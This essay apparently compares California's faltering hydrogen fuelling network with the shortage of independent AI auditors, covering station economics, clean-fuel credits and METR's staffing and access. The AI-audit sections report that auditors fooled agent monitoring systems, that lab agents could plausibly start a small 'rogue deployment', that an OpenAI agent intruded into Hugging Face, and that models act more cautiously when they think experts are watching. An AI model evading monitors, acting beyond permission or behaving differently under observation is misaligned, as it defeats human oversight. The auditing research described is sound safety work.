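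### Why the market shrank

The stations had too few cars to serve. Utilisation has averaged about 18 percent since late 2015, so most of the equipment sat idle even in the better years. But this doesn't explain why so few people bought the cars. If the main reason was a lack of stations, building more should have brought in more customers.

San Diego provides a rough test of whether a crowded station means that more drivers are waiting for capacity. In early 2023 the area had one small station, in Del Mar, with a nameplate capacity of 266 kg a day and utilisation above 90 percent, the highest in the state. A second station, with a capacity of 1,212 kg a day, opened that spring. By the third quarter, utilisation across the two was around 14 percent, so together they were selling about 210 kg a day, less than the roughly 240 kg that Del Mar had been selling alone. The number of hydrogen cars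 in the area has stayed about the same, and Del Mar has closed. The added capacity did not bring in a wave of new drivers, but the test is far from perfect, since hydrogen prices jumped across the state that same quarter and one extra station may not reassure many potential drivers.

Unreliable equipment better explains why people who already owned the cars drove them less. A station that broke down was typically out of service for about 42 hours, a serious problem for someone who can't refuel at home. The problem also occurred outside California. A station in Quebec City that served a government fleet was out of service for a third of a four-year trial, according to CleanTechnica's *When 70% Of Stations Go Dark* (2026), by Michael Barnard, an energy consultant and critic of hydrogen transport.

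Barnard also cites 2021 data from California in which maintenance took about 20 percent more hours than fuelling. Each station had about 70 minutes of maintenance a day but served only about 18 cars, for a few minutes each. With so little fuelling, the higher maintenance hours do not necessarily mean that the stations broke down often.

Car sales did not recover after station availability reached 90 percent at the end of 2025. Americans bought or leased only 233 hydrogen cars in the first eight months of 2026, roughly a tenth of California's pace in 2021. This suggests that reliability was not the main problem, but drivers had little time to learn that the stations were working. The Colton explosion came only weeks after the improvement, and most stations then stopped working.

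The accident showed how few routes hydrogen takes to the pump. Grounding one type of trailer was enough to cut off 21 stations, even though Colton was a storage yard and not a hydrogen plant. Similarly, after a 2019 explosion at a plant in Santa Clara, Air Products, a major supplier, suspended deliveries from two groups of trailers, which reduced supply in both halves of the state. The 2026 accident affected some suppliers more than others. In April, Iwatani was still receiving liquid hydrogen while True Zero's stations ran out.

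Concentrated supply explains the sudden outages and some of the longer ones. Southern California had a shortage of gaseous hydrogen that lasted several years and ended only in mid-2025. But the concentration is partly a result of the small market. A company has proposed a plant in Lancaster, north of Los Angeles, that would make 60,000 kg a day, about 14 times the 4,224 kg a day that all of California's drivers were buying. Sales that small can't support several big plants and separate delivery fleets, but many potential customers won't come without that backup supply.

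Station developers put much of the blame on the low price of credits. Under California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, sellers of cleaner fuels earn credits that sellers of dirtier fuels must buy, and eligible hydrogen stations also earn credits for capacity they don't use. The price of a credit fell from around $200 when the 2019 funding round opened to about $48 in June 2025, largely because biodiesel makers had generated so many credits. Two developers said they were waiting for the price to recover before continuing with new stations. The drop hurt stations with few customers most, because they earn most of their credits on unused capacity.

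The fall in credit prices explains much of why the pump price rose and companies abandoned their plans, although developers also cite the cost of natural gas, labor and materials. The business wasn't necessarily sound before the fall, because the credits had been covering costs that drivers would otherwise have paid. When the credits lost value, drivers had to pay more of the real cost and bought less hydrogen. The 2024 reliability grants didn't bring the pump price down.

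Battery cars are the strongest explanation for why the hydrogen fleet stayed small. At the end of 2025 California had 1.8 million of them, about 150 for every hydrogen car. They made up 16.3 percent of new car sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). Both kinds of car counted toward the state's sales rules for carmakers, and public money supported both fuel networks. Yet hydrogen car sales peaked at 3,197 a year, when fuel was cheaper and Shell was still planning to expand.

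Drivers could never find hydrogen as easily as electricity, so the sales figures don't prove they would choose battery cars if the two were equally convenient. But more hydrogen stations would remove only part of the inconvenience, because drivers still couldn't refuel overnight in their garages, as they can with a battery car. The California Energy Commission estimates in *California Surpasses 2.5 Million ZEV Sales* that Californians have about 800,000 chargers at home.

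The most likely history has two stages. First, battery cars kept the hydrogen fleet small, which left stations dependent on credits and a few suppliers. Then the credits lost value and the suppliers had trouble, so prices rose, stations failed, and even committed owners began to leave. A temporary push might have prevented the second stage, but it is much less clear that it could have fixed the first.

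### The case that this is a sequencing problem

In *The Sequencing Challenge*, Elrick, who directs the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership, accepts most of these facts but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Elrick argues that every fuel transition in American history went through a period when vehicles, fuel and infrastructure were out of step, and that the industry knows how to realign them. More production sites closer to customers would protect stations from a single accident. Joint planning by agencies, carmakers and fuel companies would make stations and vehicles arrive at the same time. Steady policy would give private investors enough confidence in the rest of the network to fund the twentieth station.

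The history supports parts of this coordination argument. Vehicles and stations got badly out of step, and policy was unsteady. In October 2025 the federal government cancelled up to $1.2 billion for a California hydrogen production program after paying out only about $30 million. But the appeal to past transitions is weak because it includes only fuels that succeeded. A fuel that failed would also have gone through a period when vehicles and stations were out of step, and people at the time could have called that a sequencing problem too.

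Barnard argues that the network is "centralized, truck dependent, maintenance intensive, and financially non-viable". Barnard thinks the yearly cost of running and maintaining a station is closer to 30 percent of its construction cost than the 3 to 4 percent planners often assume. For a $2 million station, 30 percent is $600,000 a year, or more than $30 per kilogram sold at the 2021 average of 54 kg a day, before paying for the hydrogen. Barnard finds a similar ratio in Aberdeen, Scotland, where a station that served 25 buses cost about £1 million to build and £325,000 a year to run.

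Most of that $30 is due to low sales, however. If the same station sold 300 kg a day and its maintenance bill stayed the same, the cost would drop to about $5.50 per kg. Barnard correctly replies that doubling sales would still leave the cost high, but 108 kg a day is still very little for a station to sell. The disagreement is about how much maintenance costs rise with use. More customers might save the stations if most of the bill is fixed, but not if pumps and compressors wear out in proportion to the fuel they handle. The Aberdeen figures suggest that high maintenance costs aren't just a Californian problem, but they don't show what happens to those costs at a busy station.

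A recent price cut by True Zero supports the idea that better coordination can help. The company lowered its price from $36 per kg to $25.99 at stations with liquid hydrogen and $29.99 at those with gaseous hydrogen. David Park, the partnership's industry affairs director, credits Toyota, which has taken a management stake in True Zero's owner. Unlike an independent station owner, Toyota also profits when cheaper fuel helps sell its cars. But even $25.99 is well above the 2022 price.

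Park says lower prices now depend on volume. Elrick's partnership hopes trucks will provide that volume, since they take 40 to 80 kg of hydrogen per fill, compared with 1 to 5 kg for a car. The partnership wants California to have 70,000 hydrogen trucks by 2035, with 200 stations to serve them. The state had 139 hydrogen trucks at the end of 2024. Elrick acknowledges that California has lost its rule requiring cleaner heavy vehicles, which removed a major source of expected demand.

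Developers seem more willing to build for fleets than for private drivers. In December 2026 the Energy Commission proposed $12.8 million for three projects aimed at commercial fleets. The round had attracted 20 proposals requesting a total of $140.4 million, according to the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *California Energy Commission Proposes $12.8 Million for Three Hydrogen Refueling Projects* (2026), while the 2024 offer for new car stations in Sacramento and San Francisco had attracted none. A fleet operator can promise a station a certain number of vehicles. If the trucks come, some of the new stations may also serve cars. But fleet demand would then be supporting the car network, which wouldn't show that a lack of stations was all that had held private drivers back.

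### Germany, Japan and South Korea

Other governments have run similar experiments. The table uses figures Dwedari and Acharya collected in 2025. The last column divides each government's total spending on hydrogen stations through 2024 by the number of hydrogen vehicles, including buses and trucks.

| Place | Hydrogen vehicles | Stations | Vehicles per station | Public station money per vehicle |
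|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 14,403 | 61 | 236 | $20,000 |
| South Korea | 37,557 | 215 | 175 | $28,000 |
| Germany | 3,289 | 75 | 44 | $46,000 |
| Japan | 8,991 | 151 | 60 | $106,000 |

California had the most vehicles per station and had spent the least per vehicle, so it had not built unusually far ahead of demand. Japan had built two and a half times as many stations for fewer vehicles.

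South Korea offers the best evidence for the sequencing argument. It had 36,033 hydrogen passenger cars, more than the other three places combined, and was the only one of the four to add stations since the previous assessment, with 23 more. But its fleet had grown only slightly. After more than $1 billion of public spending on stations, South Korea had a much larger hydrogen market than California's, but its growth was not yet clearly self-sustaining.

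In Germany the number of hydrogen vehicles rose by about 35 percent, or only about 800 cars, while the number of stations fell. Germany also had a supply accident in 2024, when an explosion at a plant in Leuna disrupted about a quarter of the country's stations for weeks. H2 Mobility, one of the main operators, has since cut 22 stations. In one small city, seven hydrogen garbage trucks are idle because their nearest station closed and the next is 180 km away.

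Stations can be hard to sell once their customers leave. Barnard's *When Hydrogen Transportation Assets Become Liabilities* (2026) describes a September 2026 auction in northern Germany where a fully working station, with a minimum price of €246,000, drew no bids. The buyer would have had to dismantle and remove the station, so the result is better evidence of the equipment's resale value than of local demand for hydrogen. But that value matters to anyone lending money for the next station.

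The German government is now trying trucks as well. It is offering €220 million for up to 40 stations and about 400 hydrogen trucks, according to *Germany's €220M Drive for 40 Refueling Stations and 400 Hydrogen Trucks* (Williams, 2026). Funding both at once reduces the risk that stations will lack customers or trucks will lack fuel. If each station served ten trucks, and each truck took 40 to 80 kg a day, the station would sell 400 to 800 kg a day, roughly five to nine times what the average working station in California sold in 2025.

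## How much AI audit capacity exists, and what holds it back

Every year, California reports how many hydrogen stations it has and how much fuel they could sell. AI auditing had no similar count in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues urged AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public estimates of audit capacity, updated at least every quarter. But so few organisations audit AI that their own publications give a fair idea of how much capacity exists.

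### Who can do the work today

METR had only 35 staff when its founder, Beth Barnes, spoke to Business Insider in August 2026, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR has plenty of money for its size. It received about $17 million through a group of donors in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, or about $2 million per employee. Almost all of METR's income is donations, though a contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a little.

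METR published at least eleven assessments of frontier developers between January and November 2026.

| Kind of work | Number | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Reviewing part or all of a company's own risk report | 4 | Anthropic |
| Trying to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Investigating an incident | 1 | OpenAI |
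| Assessing risks or progress from internal company evidence | 2 | Anthropic; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together |

Seven of the eleven dealt with Anthropic alone and three with OpenAI alone. Google and Meta appear only in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered all four companies. Other frontier developers, including those in China, do not appear.

The two pre-release tests examined what a single model could do, while the *Frontier Risk Report* came much closer to auditing whole companies. METR used each company's most capable internal models and private information about how its staff used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a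 large one from an active investigation. Testing a public model could not support the second conclusion, which depends on how well the company monitors its own systems.

One or two auditors can find serious problems in a few weeks. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on similar work at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. The shortage of auditors therefore mostly limits how many companies and risks they can examine.

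Several other organisations can do part of an audit. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies how models behave and why. AVERI, the institute that led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, focuses on how audits should work. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

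Established firms are also entering the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as evaluators alongside METR. Anthropic is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An employee of UL Solutions, a product-testing company, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

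Adding up the staff of all these organisations would overstate audit capacity. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access to models as the public. They mostly tested what models could do or tended to do, and rarely examined a company's risk management or safety culture. Most assessments were done only once, although companies often update their systems.

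Coverage, meaning the kinds of risk auditors can examine, is uneven too. Many firms already test whether an intruder could break into a company's servers, but far fewer people can judge whether a model would try to escape human control. Another server-security firm would add little to coverage, just as another hydrogen station in Los Angeles did nothing for drivers in Sacramento.

### Too few people who can do it

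Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger, and that it can raise the money it needs but can't find enough qualified people. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year at the time. A later job posting for a cyberattack investigator offered between $402,048 and $578,583, as noted in a critical blog post, Ottenheimer (2026), *METR DFIR Role*.

In *Quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations, Barnes also named recruiting as the main constraint, but said fundraising was part of the problem because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. The appeal is probably older than the interview, since METR was then open to some donations from AI company employees, which it no longer accepts. Money probably did hold METR back at one point, but by August 2026, $71 million in new commitments had apparently not solved the hiring problem.

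A typical audit may need a large team. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can properly check that role's work. This standard seems too strict for a light review, but it helps explain why a thorough auditor can't start small. If a developer has fifteen kinds of specialist, its auditor would need at least fifteen people before taking on a first client.

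Anthropic's new arrangement with METR shows how quickly thorough work uses up staff. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That is about a sixth of METR's staff in August. Similar teams at Google, Meta and OpenAI would bring the total to 24 people, leaving eleven for all other work, including research, fundraising and payroll.

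AI could eventually relieve the shortage, and it can already save auditors a lot of programming time. METR found that agents can finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as success is easy to check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR therefore still needs people to decide what is worth testing.

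### Access, standards and lawsuits

An evaluator needs access to a company, much as a hydrogen station needs hydrogen. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Auditors also need to be able to question the people who wrote the documents. Working inside the company makes that easier, but Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who do so will become too friendly with its staff.

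METR's investigation of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Hugging Face shows how much a company can shape an inquiry even when it cooperates. Ottenheimer, citing METR's own report, notes that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled. On their first two visits, they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They received the full set on the third visit. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. A larger team would have faced the same limits, which METR deserves credit for disclosing.

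Auditors also have to protect what companies show them. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and according to Ottenheimer they used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, developers have reason to ask about an auditor's security before sharing their most valuable secrets, and good security is expensive for a 35-person organisation.

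Without agreed standards, each audit takes longer to arrange. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts from scratch, and some developers do not name the evaluators they used. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR thanked company staff for working through a process with "no established template". Once a good template exists, the next auditor can copy it with almost no effort. METR has already shared some of its tools this way, including Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations. Anyone can use Hawk, and at least one government unit has.

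Audit methods also become outdated quickly. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, then finds the longest tasks that models can complete. That length had been doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. If the best models could complete an eight-hour task, then at that rate they could complete a 64-hour task a year later, and somebody would have to write that task and work out how long it takes people. METR's latest test suite includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its original ones. An audit firm therefore has to keep updating its tests, unlike a hydrogen station owner, who can buy a storage tank once.

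Lawsuits are a less visible deterrent. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer could sue over an honest audit that drove away customers or lowered its share price. Audit organisations have much less money than the companies they examine, and a lawsuit could cost them far more than the audit fee. Auditors would be most reluctant to take on the riskiest systems, where independent checks matter most. Independent researchers face a milder version of the problem, since a company can suspend their accounts for breaking its rules against misuse.

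Brundage and colleagues suggest a safe harbor, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want it to be narrow, because a broad one could leave nobody liable when an audited system causes harm. Developers could offer some of this protection now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate against auditors. Writing such a promise takes weeks at most, less time than training an expert.

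### Models that respond to who is asking

Even a well-staffed auditor with full access has to worry that a model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models respond differently to the same tasks depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

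The effects were small on average, so the finding doesn't make past evaluations worthless. But an auditor may be looking for something a model does once in ten thousand conversations, and a slight increase in caution could be enough to keep it from appearing in the test. A model that is more careful around experts will also look safer to them than it is for everyone else. Transluce's result concerns lab employees, but some models would probably treat outside auditors similarly, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

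Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models don't, which makes the behavior harder to detect. He told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so people or software could probably catch a complicated plot by reading that reasoning. This finding is more reassuring, but it addresses a different problem. Guessing that a user works at an AI lab is presumably much easier than planning a plot and may not require any written reasoning.

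Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is less convinced, because random samples of past conversations won't reveal a problem that hasn't happened yet. An auditor could combine the two approaches by planning tests for new dangers and using real conversations to check whether the model acts differently outside the tests. This would require access to user data, which raises privacy problems, and it would still miss behavior that is rare in both tests and real conversations.

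The remedy is research into better tests, which every auditor could then use.

### How many public auditors a government might need

The shortfall in audit capacity depends on what governments want auditors to do. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues tried to estimate how much capacity is needed in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) by comparing nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are in the United States and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

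They scored each industry on how uncertain its risks are, how badly it could harm outsiders, how hard its claims are to verify, how sensitive its information is, and how far a few companies dominate the market. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves in high-scoring industries, such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors did most of the work under public supervision in low-scoring ones, such as radio devices.

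For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that government staff or publicly appointed experts run the most dangerous and sensitive model tests, especially those that look inside a model. Private firms could handle governance, most security work and simpler tests from the outside. Because there are few advanced AI developers, direct government testing is more practical than it would be for thousands of radio manufacturers.

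The staffing estimate takes the number of public employees involved in each regime and scales it to a US AI industry then worth $25 billion a year.

| Regime | Actual public audit staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
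| Accounting, securities, radio devices | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

They consider AI closer to the regimes with many public staff, so they conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying a team of 40 by more than 30. The method also ties staffing to revenue, so if AI companies doubled their sales without training any new models, the estimate would double. The number of developers, models and serious risks would be a better guide to the workload.

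Their estimate for a single test is more useful. They assume that gathering evidence about one threat, such as help with building a biological weapon, could take up to a dozen auditors. A company audit that put a dozen people on one threat in each of the four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues propose would need 48 people, more than METR's whole staff in August. Some auditors could cover more than one threat, and a team could examine the threats one at a time, so 48 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But probably no single organisation working today could supply even half that number to each of several developers.

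The study also treats capacity as separate from market demand. Governments could hire several hundred people without waiting for a private client, as they did for aviation. But they might struggle to find them, because they would be competing with METR and the developers for the same experts, usually while offering lower salaries.

### Are lawmakers and auditors waiting for each other?

There is some evidence that a shortage of auditors holds lawmakers back, and much less that a shortage of clients holds auditors back.

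*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" that gives lawmakers reason to hesitate. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI responds by requiring companies to disclose more about their risks, partly to inform later laws. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". This comes fairly close to saying that stronger rules depend on better auditors, but the dilemma comes from not knowing enough about AI, and lawmakers could face it even if plenty of auditors were available.

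Brundage and colleagues connect capacity to law more directly. They want any mandate to be informed by realistic forecasts of how many good audits the field can supply, because demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. They also ask what standard a legally required audit would apply, since existing rules mostly require companies to have safety policies without specifying what the policies must achieve. They recommend that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, and leave open how a wider mandate should work. They strongly support auditing, so their caution helps explain why a legislator might also be cautious.

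A shortage of auditors could also cause an audit requirement to limit AI development unintentionally. The summary of Barnes's interview raises the possibility that AI companies will have to slow their releases if too few researchers can evaluate new models in time. Some people would welcome that, but a lawmaker who wants safer releases without reducing their number would have good reason to ask how many auditors there are before requiring audits.

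Illinois, however, did not wait for the field to grow before passing its audit requirement, which takes effect in 2028. Several companies have also acted before any law required them to. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. These pledges are voluntary and leave the companies plenty of control, but they count against the idea that nobody in this market will move first.

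Governments, companies and even religious groups have asked METR for help, and Barnes describes far more work than its staff can do. Donors have also supported independent measurement without a mandate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs public benchmarks, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Its largest listed grant in 2025 was $8.5 million. Little of this money pays for audits of companies, but it trains people and develops methods that auditors can use.

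METR's growth doesn't show that a commercial market would work, however. METR doesn't charge the companies it assesses, so it can expand whenever donors are willing, while a firm that depends on audit fees needs paying clients. A large consulting company can lend staff to a few AI audits and move them elsewhere if the work runs out. A specialist firm has no other work to give them, so it makes sense for it to wait for clients before expanding.

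Graduate students may also put off training as AI auditors while the whole profession consists of a few small organisations. High salaries help, but students also want to know that the job will exist in ten years. A legal requirement for audits could give them that assurance, though it would take several years to produce experienced auditors. Until then, employers would mostly be competing for the same people.

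The evidence suggests that the best-known nonprofit evaluator lacks people, access and methods more than clients. Specialist commercial firms may also lack dependable clients, and a mandate would help them more directly than the nonprofit.

### A market with room for one audit team

An audit team that costs $10 million a year and charges $2.5 million per audit would need four clients, each buying one audit a year, to break even. Its budget would pay for about twenty people at METR's top salary in August 2026, with nothing left for computing, security or offices. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* page implies that METR spent a similar amount, about $8.2 million, in one of its first years as a separate charity.

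With six clients, a single team takes in $15 million and makes a $5 million profit. If a second team enters and they split the clients evenly, each takes in $7.5 million and loses $2.5 million. The table shows yearly profit in millions of dollars, assuming one team has time for every audit.

| Clients | Profit with one team | Profit for each of two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −5 |
| 6 | +5 | −2.5 |
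| 8 | +10 | 0 |

Audit firms compete, unlike the station builder and the car maker in the earlier example, so each is better off if the other stays out. If a firm thinks a rival will enter with probability q, its expected profit from entering a six-client market is 5(1 − q) − 2.5q, or 5 − 7.5q. It should enter only if q is below two-thirds. Two equally capable firms could each see the other preparing and both give up, even though there is enough work for one.

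With three clients each, the teams could break even by raising their price to about $3.3 million per audit. Companies might pay that if the law required an audit, but those that buy audits voluntarily may stop. If a team that costs $10 million a year instead charged $500,000 per audit, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the lowest level of assurance, it would need twenty clients a year. A smaller team could do these simpler audits for less, but it would not have the experts for deeper ones.

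Voluntary demand is also fragile when there are so few clients. A team with four clients goes from breaking even to losing $2.5 million if one skips a year, and it can't easily replace that client because there are hardly any others. If the team lays off its specialists, the developers may hire them, and the team may not get them back when the client returns.

A law that required six developers to have audits would make their demand dependable, but it would not add any customers. At these prices the market would still support only one full audit team, so developers and regulators could not get a second opinion. If that team failed or lost its staff, they would have no auditor, just as Sacramento's hydrogen drivers have nowhere to refuel when their only station breaks down.

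## Paying for capacity before customers arrive

In the earlier example, six AI developers could keep one specialist audit team in business but not two. Anyone who wants a second team, so that regulators can get a second opinion, has to pay for part of it. California had a similar problem with hydrogen stations and tried several ways of paying for them. These methods differ mainly in who loses money if customers stay away and what a supplier has to do to get paid.

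### Grants to build

The California Energy Commission allocated $153.6 million to building and equipping stations for passenger cars, and $20.4 million to running and maintaining them. Developers committed about $124 million of their own, according to Dwedari and Acharya, so the state covered about 58 percent of the combined cost.

If few drivers come, the state loses the money it granted, and the owner loses its own share of the construction cost and then a little more each day the station operates. The invented station from earlier had fixed costs of $1,500 a day and earned $5 on each kilogram. Suppose $600 of those daily costs repays the construction loan, and a grant replaces that loan. The station then breaks even at 180 kg a day instead of 300, or about 257 cars instead of 429. At 84 kg a day, the average for a working California station in 2025, it would still lose $480 a day.

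An owner in that position would save money by closing. The grant doesn't change this because it has already been spent on equipment. A construction grant gives owners a reason to open a station, but they need customers or another payment to keep it open.

Shell's 50 cancelled stations would have received $41 million, or about $820,000 each. The commission could use that money elsewhere, so the cancellation cost the state little, but drivers never got the stations. Like other construction grants, the unanswered $10 million offer for Sacramento and San Francisco would have cut the cost of opening a station but not the losses afterwards.

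The commission's latest round, $45 million for commercial fleets, drew far more interest. According to the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership, the three proposed winners are adding $23.1 million to $12.8 million in grants, so private money covers about 64 percent of the cost. One of them, Total Hydrogen Development, is putting $19.5 million into a project at San Bernardino's airport in return for a $6.28 million grant. Developers seem willing to risk much more of their own money when they know who their customers will be. A government can therefore test demand cheaply by asking for matching money and seeing who offers it.

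An audit firm has much less to build than a hydrogen station. Its main cost is salaries, so a one-time grant would mostly go to paying staff until clients arrive. A $20 million grant would fund the team from the earlier example, which costs $10 million a year, for two years. If no clients had arrived by then, the team would break up. The donor might not lose everything, though, because trained auditors can join another audit organisation, whereas a hydrogen station can be almost worthless once its customers leave. The auditors can also join an AI developer, which would probably pay them more.

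Donors have paid for most of METR so far, and they carry nearly all the risk that nobody will want its work. Donors reward whatever persuades them, which could be a good research paper as easily as an audit. In METR's case, donations have funded a steady run of assessments that the companies didn't pay for. Asking for matching money would work badly, because the most likely source is the developers, and their money would compromise the auditor's independence.

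Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see grants as a good way to fund experimental tests because several groups can try different approaches and repeat each other's work, though the government has less control over quality. They suggest that governments might cover some of the costs of entering the field for two to four years, then concentrate on supervising it. California's experience with hydrogen makes that timeline look optimistic. The state chose its first grant-funded stations in 2010, and its plan for 2026–27 includes another $15 million for hydrogen refueling, according to the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *California Energy Commission Approves $95 Million to Expand ZEV Infrastructure* (2026). Auditors are more likely to stop needing subsidies quickly, because Illinois will soon require some developers to hire them.

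### Paying for unused capacity

A capacity payment is money for being able to serve, whether or not customers come. Since 2019, California has arranged such payments for hydrogen stations and fast chargers through the Low Carbon Fuel Standard (LCFS), the clean-fuel credit program that the California Air Resources Board (CARB) runs. CARB's *Zero-Emission Vehicle (ZEV) Infrastructure Crediting within the LCFS* (2021) gives the reason as "a chicken-and-egg problem" between cars and fuel stations. Under the original rules, the calculation for a hydrogen station has five steps:

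1. CARB uses a computer model to estimate how much hydrogen the station could sell in a day, and ignores anything above 1,200 kg.
2. It multiplies this capacity by the share of time the station was available that quarter.
3. It subtracts the hydrogen that the station sold, which leaves the unused capacity.
4. It works out how much carbon dioxide the unused hydrogen would have saved by replacing gasoline, and issues one credit for each metric ton.
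5. The station sells the credits to fuel companies that need them.

A station that sells no fuel at all in a quarter gets no capacity credits.

Suppose the carbon standard for gasoline is 90 grams per megajoule, and the station's hydrogen causes 100 grams of emissions per megajoule. A hydrogen car is 2.5 times as efficient as a gasoline car, so each megajoule of hydrogen saves 90 × 2.5 − 100 = 125 grams. A kilogram of hydrogen contains 120 megajoules and therefore saves 15 kg of carbon dioxide, which earns 0.015 credits.

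A station with a capacity of 800 kg a day that is available 75 percent of the time could sell 600 kg a day. If it sells only 100 kg, it earns 7.5 credits a day for the 500 kg it didn't sell. It also earns ordinary credits at about the same rate on the fuel it sells, adding another 1.5. The table shows how nine credits a day would affect a station with fixed costs of $1,500 a day and a margin of $5 per kilogram.

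| Price of a credit | Daily income from credits | Daily margin on fuel | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1,800 | $500 | +$800 |
| $71 | $639 | $500 | −$361 |
| $48 | $432 | $500 | −$568 |

At a credit price of $200, the station makes a healthy profit when customers buy a sixth of the fuel it could sell. It breaks even at about $111.

The station would still earn nine credits a day if it sold 400 kg, because each extra kilogram adds to its ordinary credits and reduces its capacity credits by the same amount. projectfinance.law's *Financing California hydrogen projects using LCFS credits* makes the same point about a fall in sales. The fuel companies that buy the credits, and probably the drivers who buy their gasoline, therefore carry much of the risk that hydrogen customers won't come.

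The station carries the risk that credits will lose value. CARB (2025) describes the scheme as "guaranteeing a certain number of LCFS credits", but the scheme does not guarantee their price. In the example, the fall from $200 to the June 2025 price of $48 cuts the station's credit income by 76 percent, even if the station does everything the state asked.

The official averages are a little higher. CARB's *Monthly LCFS Credit Transfer Activity Report for November 2025* (2025) gives $59 for the second quarter of 2025, perhaps because it includes sales at prices agreed earlier. CARB's *LCFS ZEV Infrastructure Crediting* estimates that the hydrogen stations CARB had approved for cars and medium-sized vehicles could generate about 111,000 capacity credits a quarter. These would be worth about $22 million at $200 each but only $6.6 million at $59. The state has since limited the credits that biodiesel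 can earn, and the average price recovered to $71 by July 2026, according to CARB's *Monthly LCFS Credit Transfer Activity Report for July 2026* (2026).

A guaranteed minimum price would have protected the stations, but it would have cost the public more whenever credits were cheap. It might also have kept some unpromising stations open longer.

The credits reward size more than coverage. One 1,200 kg-a-day station earns as many credits as four 300 kg-a-day stations with the same availability, and it probably costs less to build. But four stations in different neighborhoods would be within reach of more drivers. The 51 stations planned in 2025 had an average capacity of nearly 1,500 kg a day, about twice the average of the 50 then working. Credits probably weren't the only reason for the increase, since some of the new stations will also serve trucks.

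The original rule, as published on the legal information site Justia, required applicants to forecast how busy a station would be and explain how its location would help the network, but their payments didn't depend on the forecast coming true. Only owners who wanted credits for expanding a station had to prove demand, by selling at least half of the capacity CARB had already approved.

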